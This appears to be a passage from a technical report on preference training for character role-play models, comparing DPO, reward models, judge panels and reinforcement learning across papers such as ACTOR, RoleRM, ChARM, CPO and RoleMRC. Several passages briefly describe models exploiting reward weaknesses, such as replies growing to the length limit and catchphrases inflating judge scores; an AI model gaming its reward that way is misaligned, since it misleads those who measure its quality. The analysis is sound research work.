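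Song and colleagues then continued from the DPO model with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a judge model scored them against the reference for that phase, and training favoured replies that scored above their group's average. The comparison that includes this stage covers only four of the five novels, so its other figures differ slightly from those above:

| Stage | Overall score |
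|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0 |
| SFT | 57.3 |
| DPO | 60.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 68.2 |

The new stage also recovered the performance lost on scenes from the book. Similar answers in two neighbouring phases can both get full marks when scored against a reference, but in a preference pair one of them has to be labelled worse.

Scores for single replies, which the training had rewarded, rose by about 9 points with all three judge models. The main judge's score for whether the character developed properly over the story also rose, by 5.7 points, but the scores from the other two judges, including the one that had supplied the rewards, fell by 5.0 and 5.8. Each reward covered a single phase, so the training never rewarded the right progression from one phase to the next.

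The trained model uses the arc. When Song and colleagues gave the DPO model another character's arc under the right character's name, its scores for single replies fell 4.7 points below its scores with no arc. The reference answers are less certain, because the same automatic process produced them and the arcs. Readers who checked 15 of the answers without seeing the arcs found them all defensible, but all 15 were for Ron Weasley. The model gives only one reply to each probe, so ARCANE doesn't test whether a character would stay in the right phase through a conversation, or whether a user could talk the character out of it.

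### Real actions against invented ones

Models wrote both replies in ARCANE's pairs. *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) instead took its chosen replies from what characters say and do in novels, including deliberate silence. For each real action, a language model invented three that were plausible in the situation but wrong for the character, then revised them to match the real one in length and form. The invented action closest in length to the real one became the rejected reply. The resulting dataset has 270,856 pairs from 115 works, with a median of 13 words for both chosen and rejected actions.

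The context contains the current scene, recent events, earlier turning points and a character profile. When a character makes an important decision, the system checks whether their experiences since the profile's last version have changed them lastingly, and if so, it rewrites the profile. Names and titles are hidden so that the model can't rely on recalling the book.

Gao and colleagues add an imitation term to DPO, because DPO alone can widen the gap between two actions without making the real one more likely:

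L = L_DPO − (α / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x)

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the real action, and α weights the new term, the SFT loss per token. α was 1 for two Qwen models and 0.25 for a Llama model. Without a comparison that leaves the new term out, we can't tell how much it contributed to the results.

The test asks a model to pick the real action from four options. Some questions come from later in the same books, and others from 28 works that the model never trained on:

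| Model | Same books, before | Same books, after | New books, before | New books, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 80.2% | 71.4% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.0% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 77.6% |

The profile has to change as the character changes. For example, one question is set at the end of *A Christmas Carol*, when the reformed Scrooge's clerk arrives late. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had Scrooge punish the clerk, as he would have done at the start of the book. The trained model correctly had him raise the clerk's salary. If the profile had still described a miser, that answer would have looked out of character. Mara's profile would need a similar update if her brother's letter changed her permanently.

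The gains carry over to new books, but the wording of the options may reveal some of the answers. Random guessing would score 25%, and the models scored around 70% or more before training. In one published question, the profile of a young law student doesn't describe his temperament. The right answer is that he "behaves agreeably", while the wrong ones have him show "open disdain", defer "slavishly" or act with "ardent presumption". Anyone could get this right by picking the mildest option, without reading the profile. The rejected actions in training came from the same process as the wrong options, so the models may partly have learned what invented actions look like. They do use some of the context, since removing the profile or the recent events lowered all three trained models' scores.

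Gao and colleagues also had the models act out scenes from novels over several turns, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. After training, the average score out of 100 rose from 10.4 to 22.0 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 24.7 to 28.4 for the 14B model. But the 14B model's score for fidelity to the character fell from 43.0 to 38.5. In a scene from *Wuthering Heights*, the trained 7B model wrote two turns for the housekeeper Ellen Dean in which she speaks as the dying Heathcliff.

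## Getting reliable judgements of which reply is better

When a trainer deliberately writes a fault into one reply of a pair, the trainer already knows which reply is better. Replies that a model writes freely have no such label, so the trainer needs another way to compare them. The judgement can come from trained annotators, a reward model trained on earlier preferences, a general language model acting as judge, or several judges together.

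DPO trains the model towards whichever reply is labelled "chosen", so a wrong label trains it in the wrong direction. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, they cancel out another quarter, leaving about half of the training signal at the start of training. A consistent bias does more damage because it doesn't cancel out. If a judge always favours the longer reply, Mara will learn to ramble, and more labels from that judge won't correct this.

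### How far people agree

Human judgements are the standard against which every other judge is checked, but they are expensive, and people often disagree. *CPO* paid participants 18 yuan per sample. At that rate, having five people judge 200 pairs of conversations costs 18,000 yuan, or roughly $2,500. In one of the paper's tests, three graduate students compared 15-turn conversations, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.473 (Fleiss's κ, which can be used with more than two raters).

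Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, got cleaner labels by keeping only clear-cut pairs. They wanted to test how well reward models judge role-play. The better replies came from dialogue that people had written for novels, films and television. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote competing replies and also rephrased the human lines, so that style wouldn't give them away. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language processing, then compared the replies in seven categories:

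- narrative (introducing a story, advancing it and working in the user's ideas)
- scene transition
- role consistency
- instruction following
- safety
- coherence over several turns
- attractiveness, meaning how well the reply holds the user's interest

The annotators also applied five general standards, including helpfulness and correctness. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if the chosen reply was better on at least one dimension and no worse on any other. Annotators settled disagreements by majority vote. In one count, an automatic filter kept 713 of 1,000 candidate pairs, and the annotators kept 172 of those.

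This rule would exclude pairs in which each reply is better in a different respect, such as the first two answers to the trawlerman's wife. The labels on the remaining pairs are more trustworthy, but a judge's accuracy on those pairs probably overstates its accuracy on ordinary ones.

The rephrasing also cut annotator disagreement from 14.2% of pairs to 2.8%. Human lines had sometimes looked less polished than the machine's, and Ding and colleagues report that this misled even trained annotators.

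### How well models judge role-play

The table shows how often different judges picked the annotators' chosen reply. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | All seven categories | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Role-play reward model | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| InternLM2 20B | General reward model | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | General reward model | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Language model | 69.3% | 59.9% |
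| GPT-4o | Language model | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| CharacterRM | Role-play reward model | 61.1% | 56.3% |

The overall figure for GPT-5 mini is from the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*. Ding and colleagues had the language models both choose the better reply and score each reply separately, then reported whichever result was higher. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

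RoleRM is Ding and colleagues' own model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on human rankings of replies. Its accuracy is 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best general model, a lead they describe in relative terms as more than 24%. Some of this lead arises because RoleRM's training data resembles the benchmark. The people who ranked the training replies used the same seven categories as the benchmark, and some of the dialogues came from the same collections. Testing RoleRM on another group's labels would show how much of the lead remains.

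The role consistency results also rest on few examples. The percentages imply about 71 pairs, of which RoleRM got 57 right and InternLM2 got 48.

On role consistency, CharacterRM got about 40 of the 71 pairs right, which guessing could easily produce. This score is more worrying because researchers use CharacterRM widely. It is the scoring model for CharacterEval, and *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* still relied on it in June 2026.

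Language may be part of the reason. CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark, and according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*, its developers built CharacterRM on the Baichuan model using labels from 12 annotators. RoleRMBench draws on both English and Chinese collections, but Ding and colleagues don't break the results down by language, so the size of this effect is unknown. Language is unlikely to explain everything, since CharacterRM scored 72% on instruction following and 67% on scene transitions in RoleRMBench. CharacterRM also learned to score replies on separate metrics rather than to choose between two replies.

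A weak scorer can still detect a real difference between two models if its errors are random and its scores are averaged over thousands of replies. Using it to label individual pairs is much riskier. Even the averages can understate a change, as they did for Qwen-7B in Ji and colleagues' study, where human raters saw a much clearer improvement.

Reward models are cheap to run, but the labels that train them cost money. RoleRM needed rankings for about 35,000 conversations. A trainer can avoid this expense by using a language model's scores as training data, with some loss of accuracy. *MMRole* (2024), a study of role-play with images, trained a reward model to copy GPT-4's scores, and the reward model's scores correlated slightly less with human scores than GPT-4's did. Both models were less reliable on some metrics than on others, and *MMRole* notes that personality consistency is much harder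 to score than fluency.

### Turning one ranking into several pairs

Ding and colleagues had annotators rank five replies at a time, starting with the best and the worst. Suppose an annotator ranks these answers to the trawlerman's wife, who has asked Mara whether her husband will come home:

| Rank | Reply |
|---|---|
| A | "I don't know. Wind's dropped. That helps him." |
| B | "I can't say. Nobody can." |
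| C | "He will. Put the kettle on." |
| D | "I am unable to offer reassurance, as survival depends on a number of factors." |
| E | "As an AI, I can't predict this, but here are five ways to cope with waiting." |

There are three ways to turn the ranking into preference pairs. The last column of the next table shows how often, on average, a second judge would be expected to agree with the label if neighbouring replies' hidden Bradley-Terry scores were 0.5 apart. Expected agreement would then be σ(0.5) = 62% for two neighbours and σ(2) = 88% for A and E.

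| Strategy | Pairs | Number | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E | 4 | 62% |
| Best and worst | A over B, C, D and E; B, C and D over E | 7 | 75% |
| All combinations | The seven above, plus B over C, B over D, C over D | 10 | 72% |

Labels are least certain for pairs of replies that are adjacent in the ranking. An annotator who cares more about honesty than voice would put D above C, and if the data contains only the four adjacent pairs, that choice affects a quarter of it. The seven pairs that include the best or worst reply leave out the comparison between C and D. Using all ten pairs includes it, but it is then only a tenth of the data.

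Ding and colleagues trained a reward model with each strategy, and the results fit this pattern. Training on neighbours didn't converge reliably. With the best and worst replies, accuracy rose early and then fluctuated. With all combinations, it rose steadily for two epochs and dipped slightly in the third. After they removed labels the annotators were unsure of, the all-combinations model learned faster and kept its accuracy, making it the best of the three. It improved again after several experts jointly rechecked the best and worst replies in the uncertain groups and added those pairs back.

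These results appear only as training curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. RoleRM's 88.3% came after retraining on a wider mix that included about 100,000 general preference pairs, so that score isn't due to the pairing strategy alone.

The trouble with neighbours doesn't count against hard negatives, which are close to the chosen reply in wording but not in quality.

A trainer should also check which criteria the annotators used to rank replies. Ding and colleagues' guide lists five signs of the best reply, including empathy, advancing the plot and encouraging the user to continue, but only one mentions the character's personality. Annotators who follow it could rank a warm, talkative reply from Mara above one that fits her profile better.

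### Giving doubtful labels less weight

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats a pair that everyone would agree on the same way as one that was nearly a tie. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, add a margin that varies from pair to pair:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − M)

M = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

Here r is the reward model's score, and π is the probability that the same network would generate a given reply. M is large when the network would be much more likely to generate the chosen reply than the rejected one. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the label is right.

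Suppose the chosen reply's score is already 1.5 higher than the rejected one's. The strength of the next push is 1 minus σ(1.5 − M):

| M | Interpretation | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network agrees with the label | 0.38 |
| 0 | The network has no preference | 0.18 |
| −1 | The network disagrees with the label | 0.08 |

The pair whose label matches the network's ranking gets about five times as much weight as the one whose label contradicts it. *AMaPO*, a method for training language models directly on preferences, does nearly the opposite by emphasizing pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The first approach is better when the mismatch comes from a wrong label, and the second is better when the model hasn't yet learned the preference.

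This choice matters for unusual characters. A network trained mostly as an assistant may give "I loved my career" a higher probability than "Fog, sometimes. Not the forms". M is then negative, and a correct label loses weight. To limit this, Fang and colleagues add a small SFT term that keeps the network good at role-play. Without it, agreement with people fell from 68.6% to 65.0% for knowledge and from 66.4% to 61.5% for attractiveness. M also depends on length, because a longer reply usually has a lower total log-probability, so the formula tends to treat a pair as a clear case when the rejected reply is long.

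Fang and colleagues trained two reward models on Qwen2.5 7B, one for consistency with the character's knowledge and background and one for attractiveness, using about 9,500 pairs labelled by experts. They then compared the models' choices with human labels. These are the results for the knowledge model:

| Training | Characters seen in training | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 62.2% | 50.8% |
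| With the margin | 73.8% | 63.4% |
| With the margin and self-training | 74.4% | 64.4% |

The ordinary model did about as well as chance on pairs of replies for new characters. The margin helped a great deal, but the best version still disagreed with people on more than a third of these pairs.

In the self-training stage, the reward model scores unlabelled pairs and adds those it is confident about to its training data. For the least certain pairs, a language model or a simple edit makes the rejected reply worse, for example by writing it for a different character or deleting the actions in brackets. Deleting those actions could teach the reward model to favour stage directions, which CharacterEval already rewards. More rounds of self-training didn't always help. In one run, the attractiveness model's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.6% after two rounds, then fell to 58.8% after four.

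Fang and colleagues also released RoleplayPref, a dataset of 16,888 dialogues in Chinese and English with 1,108 characters. Language models play both the character and the user, and six models each write a candidate reply. The trained reward model, not people, scores these replies, so a model trained on the scores inherits the reward model's errors, including those on unfamiliar characters.

Better labels led to better DPO results, at least on CharacterEval. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 6,864 examples from RoleplayPref. The model's average score was 3.25 before DPO, 3.26 with labels from the ordinary reward model, and 3.58 with labels from the reward model that used the margin. Self-training made no further difference to that score. On the researchers' own benchmark, where GPT-4o is the judge, the gain was much smaller, from 3.87 to 3.91 in Chinese and from 3.83 to 3.91 in English.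 In Chinese, the score for knowledge of the character fell slightly.

### Scoring replies side by side

A language model that scores each reply separately often gives nearly the same mark to all of them. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning that favours replies scoring above their group's average, like the kind Song and colleagues used. One such method, GRPO, uses this formula:

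advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four replies score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the last reply gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage if it had won decisively, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. But a difference of 0.02 may be only noise, since a judge can score the same reply differently on another run.

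*CPO* addresses this by showing the judge all the replies to a context at once and asking for scores that reflect how they compare. To test the method, the researchers had people and three judge models score five replies to each of 50 contexts. Joint scoring improved the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Joint scores can also supply pairs for DPO. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each context and had Qwen2.5 72B score them, then used the highest-scoring reply as the chosen one and the lowest as the rejected one. The table gives average CharacterEval scores:

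| Model | Before DPO | DPO, replies scored separately | DPO, replies scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.49 |

With separate scoring, a fall in conversational ability from 3.71 to 3.34 cancelled Qwen's gains in consistency and attractiveness. Joint scoring prevented almost all of that fall. The advantage of joint scoring was small for Llama and disappeared on CharacterBench.

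However, the DPO models' replies grew until their average length reached the 128-token limit, and the researchers suspect that this inflated the models' scores. In their reinforcement learning runs, replies also reached the limit within a few steps unless a penalty kept them shorter. Scoring replies jointly makes the comparison more consistent, but a judge biased toward long replies will still favor the longest one in the group.

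The reinforcement learning method that gives *CPO* its name combines joint scores with the length penalty. It slightly outperformed GRPO on CharacterEval, averaging 3.36 against 3.30 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.20 against 3.16 for Llama. Llama had already scored 3.20 before either method, so *CPO* left its average unchanged while GRPO lowered it.

The researchers also compared whole conversations in a test called CharacterArena. Two models play the same character in the same scenario, each for 15 turns with the same user simulator (a model that plays the human side), and DeepSeek-R1 picks the better conversation. Each model's earlier replies therefore affect the rest of its conversation. *CPO* won more often than GRPO and SFT, although its lead was smaller when people judged. The test is a weak measure of persona consistency, because the judge puts attractiveness first and treats fidelity to the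 character as secondary. The test also uses the same characters that *CPO* trained on.

### Panels of judges and combined metrics

A panel seems an obvious way to correct a single judge's mistakes. In a check on 200 pairs of conversations, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people 73.9% of the time even when all five annotators had made the same choice. If three judges of that quality made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 83% of the time:

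0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 ≈ 0.83

But judges tend to fail on the same pairs. In the same check, all three models became less accurate as the annotators' agreement fell. If they make exactly the same mistakes, their vote is no better than one judge's and costs three times as much. A panel is more useful for finding doubtful pairs, which the trainer can send to people. Even a unanimous panel may share a bias towards long or polished replies.

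*PersoDPO* (Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) combines several automatic metrics instead. Six language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 1,500 prompts. The paper's subtitle mentions "multi-LLM evaluation", but these models wrote the replies and didn't vote on them. Four metrics scored the replies for coherence and fit with the persona, and a further score rewarded the right length and format. Replies whose total scores were far enough apart became preference pairs, about 9,000 in all. Pairs with a bigger gap got more weight in training.

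The persona in these prompts belongs to the user, so the task is to tailor an answer to someone, not to play a character. Afzoon and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model on the pairs and compared it with a version that had learned only to prefer replies in the correct format:

| Metric | DPO on format alone | *PersoDPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the persona | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Closeness to the persona | 0.29 | 0.44 |
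| Following from the conversation | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Overall coherence | 0.98 | 0.70 |

*PersoDPO* used the same four metrics to choose its training pairs and to grade the result. Scores rose on three of them, which shows that the model learned to satisfy those metrics, but people might not have noticed an improvement. The comparison also favours *PersoDPO*, since the other model's training pairs had nothing to do with personas. The other model still scored clearly higher on overall coherence.

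### Checking the labels before training

A trainer who can't afford to have people label everything can have them check a judge in four steps before relying on it.

Blind human comparisons provide a check on the judge model. At least three people should compare the same 200 or so pairs of replies, without knowing which model wrote each reply or what the judge decided. They should see the full profile and conversation, and be allowed to answer "no difference". If the judge agrees with their majority on 75% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Labels from another language model are cheaper but a poor substitute. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that benchmarks labelled by GPT-4o predicted a reward model's usefulness in practice less well than benchmarks labelled by people.

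**2. Measuring agreement separately for each criterion.** *RAIDEN Benchmark* (Wu, Sun and colleagues) focuses each judgement on one quality to make it less subjective. Separate questions also show where a judge is weak. For example, a judge may recognise Mara's voice but miss her lies, which an overall score would hide.

Raw agreement can be misleading for qualities that rarely come up, such as honesty. Suppose two annotators each say that 85% of pairs show no difference in honesty. They would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance alone (0.85² + 0.15²). If they actually agree on 88%, then

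κ = (0.88 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.53

For voice, suppose that each annotator prefers each reply half the time and they agree on 80% of pairs. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.60. The annotators agree less often about voice, but their labels for it are more reliable once chance agreement is taken into account. If people can't agree on a criterion, the trainer should rewrite the question before concluding that the judge is at fault.

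Some judges favour whichever reply comes first, so the judge should see every pair in both orders. If swapping the order changes the winner, the pair should count as a tie, as it does in Ding and colleagues' test. Ties don't belong in the training data, but the number for each criterion is worth recording. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for length, because a judge can favour the longer reply in either position. The trainer can check for this preference by comparing the judge's accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter reply with its accuracy on the rest.

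**4. Labelling and testing should use different judges.** A model can learn the labelling judge's biases, and the same judge will then reward them in the test. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* uses a Qwen3 model for the training reward and other models for its benchmarks. Different judges can still share biases, though. A reward model trained on GPT-4's scores probably has some of GPT-4's preferences, so one shouldn't be used to test a model trained with the other.

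After training, people should compare replies in a new blind sample that includes some from the trained model. A judge that did well on the original sample may do much worse on this one, because training on thousands of its judgements may have pushed the model toward replies that the judge overrates.

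## Training on pairs of single replies

Once the pairs have labels that people mostly agree with, training follows a fairly standard procedure:

1. Divide the data by character. With 100 characters, the trainer might use 80 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for the final test. Characters from the same book should stay together, because their profiles mention each other.
2. Fine-tune the model on good replies (SFT), so that it already writes roughly the right kind of reply.
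3. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model.
4. Train the other copy on the pairs with DPO.
5. At regular intervals, have the model write new replies for the second group of characters. Compare them blind with the SFT model's replies, and keep the version that writes the best ones.

If the data were divided by pair instead of by character, the model could do well by memorizing Mara. Fang and colleagues' ordinary reward model did no better than chance on new characters, which shows how much this can matter.

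Pair accuracy, the share of pairs for which Δ⁺ is larger than Δ⁻, is not a reliable substitute for the last step, because it can be perfect when the replies haven't improved. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to reason briefly and then rewrite a plain sentence in a character's style. Ordinary DPO reached 100% pair accuracy by step 60, but the style score stayed at its SFT level of 0.610. According to Zhu, the model could tell the replies apart by their reasoning and didn't need to learn anything about style. When both replies in a pair had the same reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82% and 95%, and the style score rose to 0.632.

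### β, learning rate and number of passes

The right β depends on reply length. With β = 0.1, the training push drops to a fifth of its starting strength once the gap between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ reaches about 22. If both replies have 250 tokens, reaching that gap requires an average change of 0.044 per token. If they have 13 tokens, as Mara's answers about waiting do if we count each word as a token, the average change is 0.85, enough to make each token of the chosen reply 2.3 times as likely. A β that works for long chat answers may be too low for a character who gives short replies.

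The learning rate sets the size of each update. Zhu used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, while *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times as high, with the same β of 0.1. The best rate also depends on the model, the batch size and how many of the weights the trainer updates, so there is no standard value. Every update changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so a sensible approach is to start low and raise the rate only if the generated replies hardly change.

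More passes through the data give the model more chances to learn each pair, but they also tend to continue problems that began in the first pass. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen replies over four passes. Of the replies whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three. Trainers should therefore check the chosen replies' probabilities after one pass and not expect a second pass to reverse a drop.

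### When the good reply becomes less likely

DPO can reduce its loss while making the good reply less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities. The table compares the first worked example, about Tull's pie advice and the five strategies for family conflict, with a second possible result. Both use β = 0.1.

| | First example | Second example |
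|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, pie advice (chosen) | +2 | −2 |
| Change in log-probability, five strategies (rejected) | −3 | −7 |
| Gap | 5 | 5 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Pie advice, compared with the start | 7.4 times as likely | 0.14 times as likely |
| Five strategies, compared with the start | 0.05 times as likely | 0.0009 times as likely |

The loss, margin and pair accuracy are identical in the two columns, but in the right-hand column both replies have lost probability, so other replies must have gained it. Suppose that before training, 40% of the model's answers were blunt advice in Tull's voice, 40% were lists of strategies and 20% were something else. If every answer in the first two groups changed by the factors in the right-hand column, blunt advice would fall to about 5%, the lists would almost disappear, and "something else" would make up about 95%. That group might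 include other good lines for Tull as well as recipes and half-finished sentences, and this pair does nothing to distinguish between them.

Such falls are common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that the average log-probability had fallen for chosen and rejected replies alike. *From r to Q* (2024) explains why this is expected when SFT comes first. For replies drawn from the reference model, the average change is

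average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average change can't be positive. SFT makes the reference model's output resemble the chosen replies, so their average log-probability should fall as DPO moves the model away from the reference. In the paper's experiments, it fell when DPO followed SFT, but without SFT the chosen replies stayed more likely than at the start.

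A modest drop is therefore normal, but it matters more in shorter replies. A drop of 2 makes each token about 0.8% less likely when spread over 250 tokens, and 14% less likely when spread over 13.

It also matters which replies gain the lost probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites research by Razin and colleagues, who found that the shift is catastrophic only when probability moves to replies with the opposite meaning. They link the worst cases to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations. This is a concern for hard negatives. "No. I waited nine days" and "Yes. I waited nine days" are nearly the same sentence, but only one is honest. Zhu saw the chosen replies' probabilities fall throughout training and attributed this to the many words each pair shared. Near copies remove shortcuts, but they make it more important to check what the model writes.

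### Keeping the good reply likely

One remedy is an imitation term like the one in *ACTOR*, whose weight this report calls λ. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows why it helps. As the rejected reply's probability approaches zero, DPO's upward push on the chosen reply's probability fades, but the imitation term continues to raise it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* included such a term in its experiments, and the chosen replies' probabilities hardly fell. There was no run without the term, so they might not have fallen much without it either.

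*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried λ values from 0.01 to 0.5 for general chat and got the best benchmark result with 0.03. At 0.5, the imitation term (λ times the SFT loss) was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low as a total for a whole chat reply. If the loss is averaged per token, the weight on a reply's total loss is λ divided by the reply's length. The same λ then acts about 19 times as strongly on a 13-token line as on a 250-token answer, so a value tuned on general chat may be far too strong for Mara.

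Another remedy is a stronger penalty on divergence from the reference model. DPO already penalizes divergence through β, but β limits the gap between the two replies' probabilities and doesn't stop both from falling. A trainer can add an explicit penalty by sampling replies from the current model and adding the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) to the loss. This also restrains replies that appear in no pair, such as Tull's half-finished sentences.

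*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, which works on individual chosen replies instead. As a chosen reply becomes less likely, its effective β rises and pulls it back towards its original probability. Of the chosen replies whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling, compared with 99.63% under DPO. A trainer would still have to check that the replies are better.

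### Exaggerated catchphrases

A model can also learn the right trait but overdo it. If the chosen replies contain "Aye" more often than the rejected ones, DPO will make "Aye" more likely, and the loss sets no target for how often the word should appear.

Zhu's experiment involved pairs of this kind. The model wrote the rejected replies from a prompt without the character's typical words and punctuation, so those replies kept the meaning but sounded bland. The style score measures how close a rewritten sentence is to the character's usual style, according to a classifier. To prevent a model from scoring well by scattering catchphrases, the valid style score counts a sentence as zero unless its meaning is similar enough to the original's. The usual threshold for similarity is 0.75, but Zhu also tried others:

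| Similarity required | After SFT | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.714 | 0.064 |
| 0.70 | 0.631 | 0.675 | 0.044 |
| 0.75 | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.80 | 0.565 | 0.571 | 0.006 |

The stricter the requirement on meaning, the less DPO helped. Without any threshold, the style score rose from 0.656 to 0.730, while average similarity of meaning fell from 0.897 to 0.878. DPO evidently strengthened the characters' style, but part of the gain came from sentences that had moved away from their intended meaning. Zhu tested the significance of differences between the DPO model and three other systems, but not the SFT version, so the gain of 0.022 could also be partly chance.

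A judge model may reward exaggeration. Zhu prompted GLM-4.7, a much larger model, with a list of each character's typical words and two examples, without training it. Its version of a message asking whether an earthquake had frightened anyone included a cat noise, a star emoticon, the character's nickname and an invitation to come and chat. The judge, DeepSeek V3, gave this version full marks for persona, relevance and preserving the original intent. GLM-4.7 averaged 4.92 out of 5 for persona over the whole test, compared with 3.14 for the DPO model and 2.79 for the SFT model, but its valid style score was only 0.194.

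Human raters were less impressed with GLM-4.7. They gave it 3.24 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, against 4.41 for the DPO model, but rated GLM-4.7's sentences slightly more natural (3.02 against 2.83). The raters didn't see the SFT version that DPO started from, so their scores don't show what DPO added. The task was also to rewrite single sentences, where a catchphrase is less tiresome than in the twentieth reply of a conversation.

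Someone training Mara could count "Aye", sea metaphors and stage directions in each version's replies and compare the counts with those in the chosen replies. If the model uses "Aye" twice as often as the chosen replies do, it is overusing the word. Adding pairs in which the chosen reply is plain and the rejected one overuses these markers would teach the model to limit them.

### Effects on other abilities

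Lu and colleagues built *RoleMRC* to test whether a model can stay in character while following instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 80,000 example replies, then ran one pass of DPO on 28,000 pairs. Half of the pairs came from a general dataset. In the rest, the chosen reply is in the character's voice, and the rejected one gives a plain version of the answer or refusal. GPT-4 Turbo then marked replies to test prompts as right or wrong:

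| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the character's knowledge | 67.8% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Character's style | 67.3% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 96.5% |
| Extra formatting rules | 52.5% | 79.1% | 59.5% | 79.8% |
| System rule that forbids answering | 73.8% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Instructions over two turns | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 86.8% |

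DPO helped most with style, which is the main difference between the two replies in each role-play training pair. The gains on forbidden answers are less certain than they look because, judging by the percentages, the test used only 42 prompts, and each model improved on four of them.

In the last test, the user repeats a question that the character has declined to answer and says that the character's knowledge is now unlimited. The character should then attempt an answer if the question was only outside its expertise, but still decline if the text it was given doesn't contain the answer. Lu and colleagues describe the lower scores after DPO as an "alignment tax". Llama's score fell by about four replies out of 400, which could easily be chance, but Qwen's fell by about 17. The test has only two turns, which are too few to reveal persona drift.

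Lu and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model without retraining it. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between the SFT and DPO versions and multiplied their output by 0.999999. The two-turn score rose to 92.0%, but the score for forbidden answers fell from 83.3% to 73.8%, and style fell from 97.0% to 94.5%. A change that small should hardly affect what a model writes, so the score differences may reflect noise in the tests more than the repair.

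DPO also made the wording of replies less like that of the reference answers. BLEU, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, fell from 0.178 to 0.106 for Llama and from 0.196 to 0.124 for Qwen. This is consistent with DPO usually lowering the probability of the chosen replies. The judge's scores mostly rose at the same time, so the new wording seems to have been at least as good.

Across nine general tests, the clearest loss was in competition mathematics, where SFT lowered Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 12.8% and Qwen's from 36.8% to 32.7%. DPO barely changed either score, so a trainer who ran the mathematics test only before SFT and after DPO might wrongly blame DPO for the drop. Llama's average over the nine tests still rose, from 38.1 to 42.2 after SFT and 43.3 after DPO, largely because it became much better at following instructions. Meta's own chat version of the same model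 averaged 49.9.

The imitation term doesn't solve this problem. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found that abilities outside the training task declined even though the chosen replies remained likely. Mixing general examples into both stages, as Lu and colleagues did, is a more direct precaution. They don't report a run on role-play data alone, so their results don't show how much the general examples helped.

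### Reinforcement learning with role-play rewards

Fixed pairs become less useful as the model changes. Once it has stopped offering Tull's users five strategies, it learns little more from pairs in which such a list is the rejected reply, and it may have developed a new fault that none of the pairs cover. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies throughout training and a reward scores them, so training can respond to its current faults. But the model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward.

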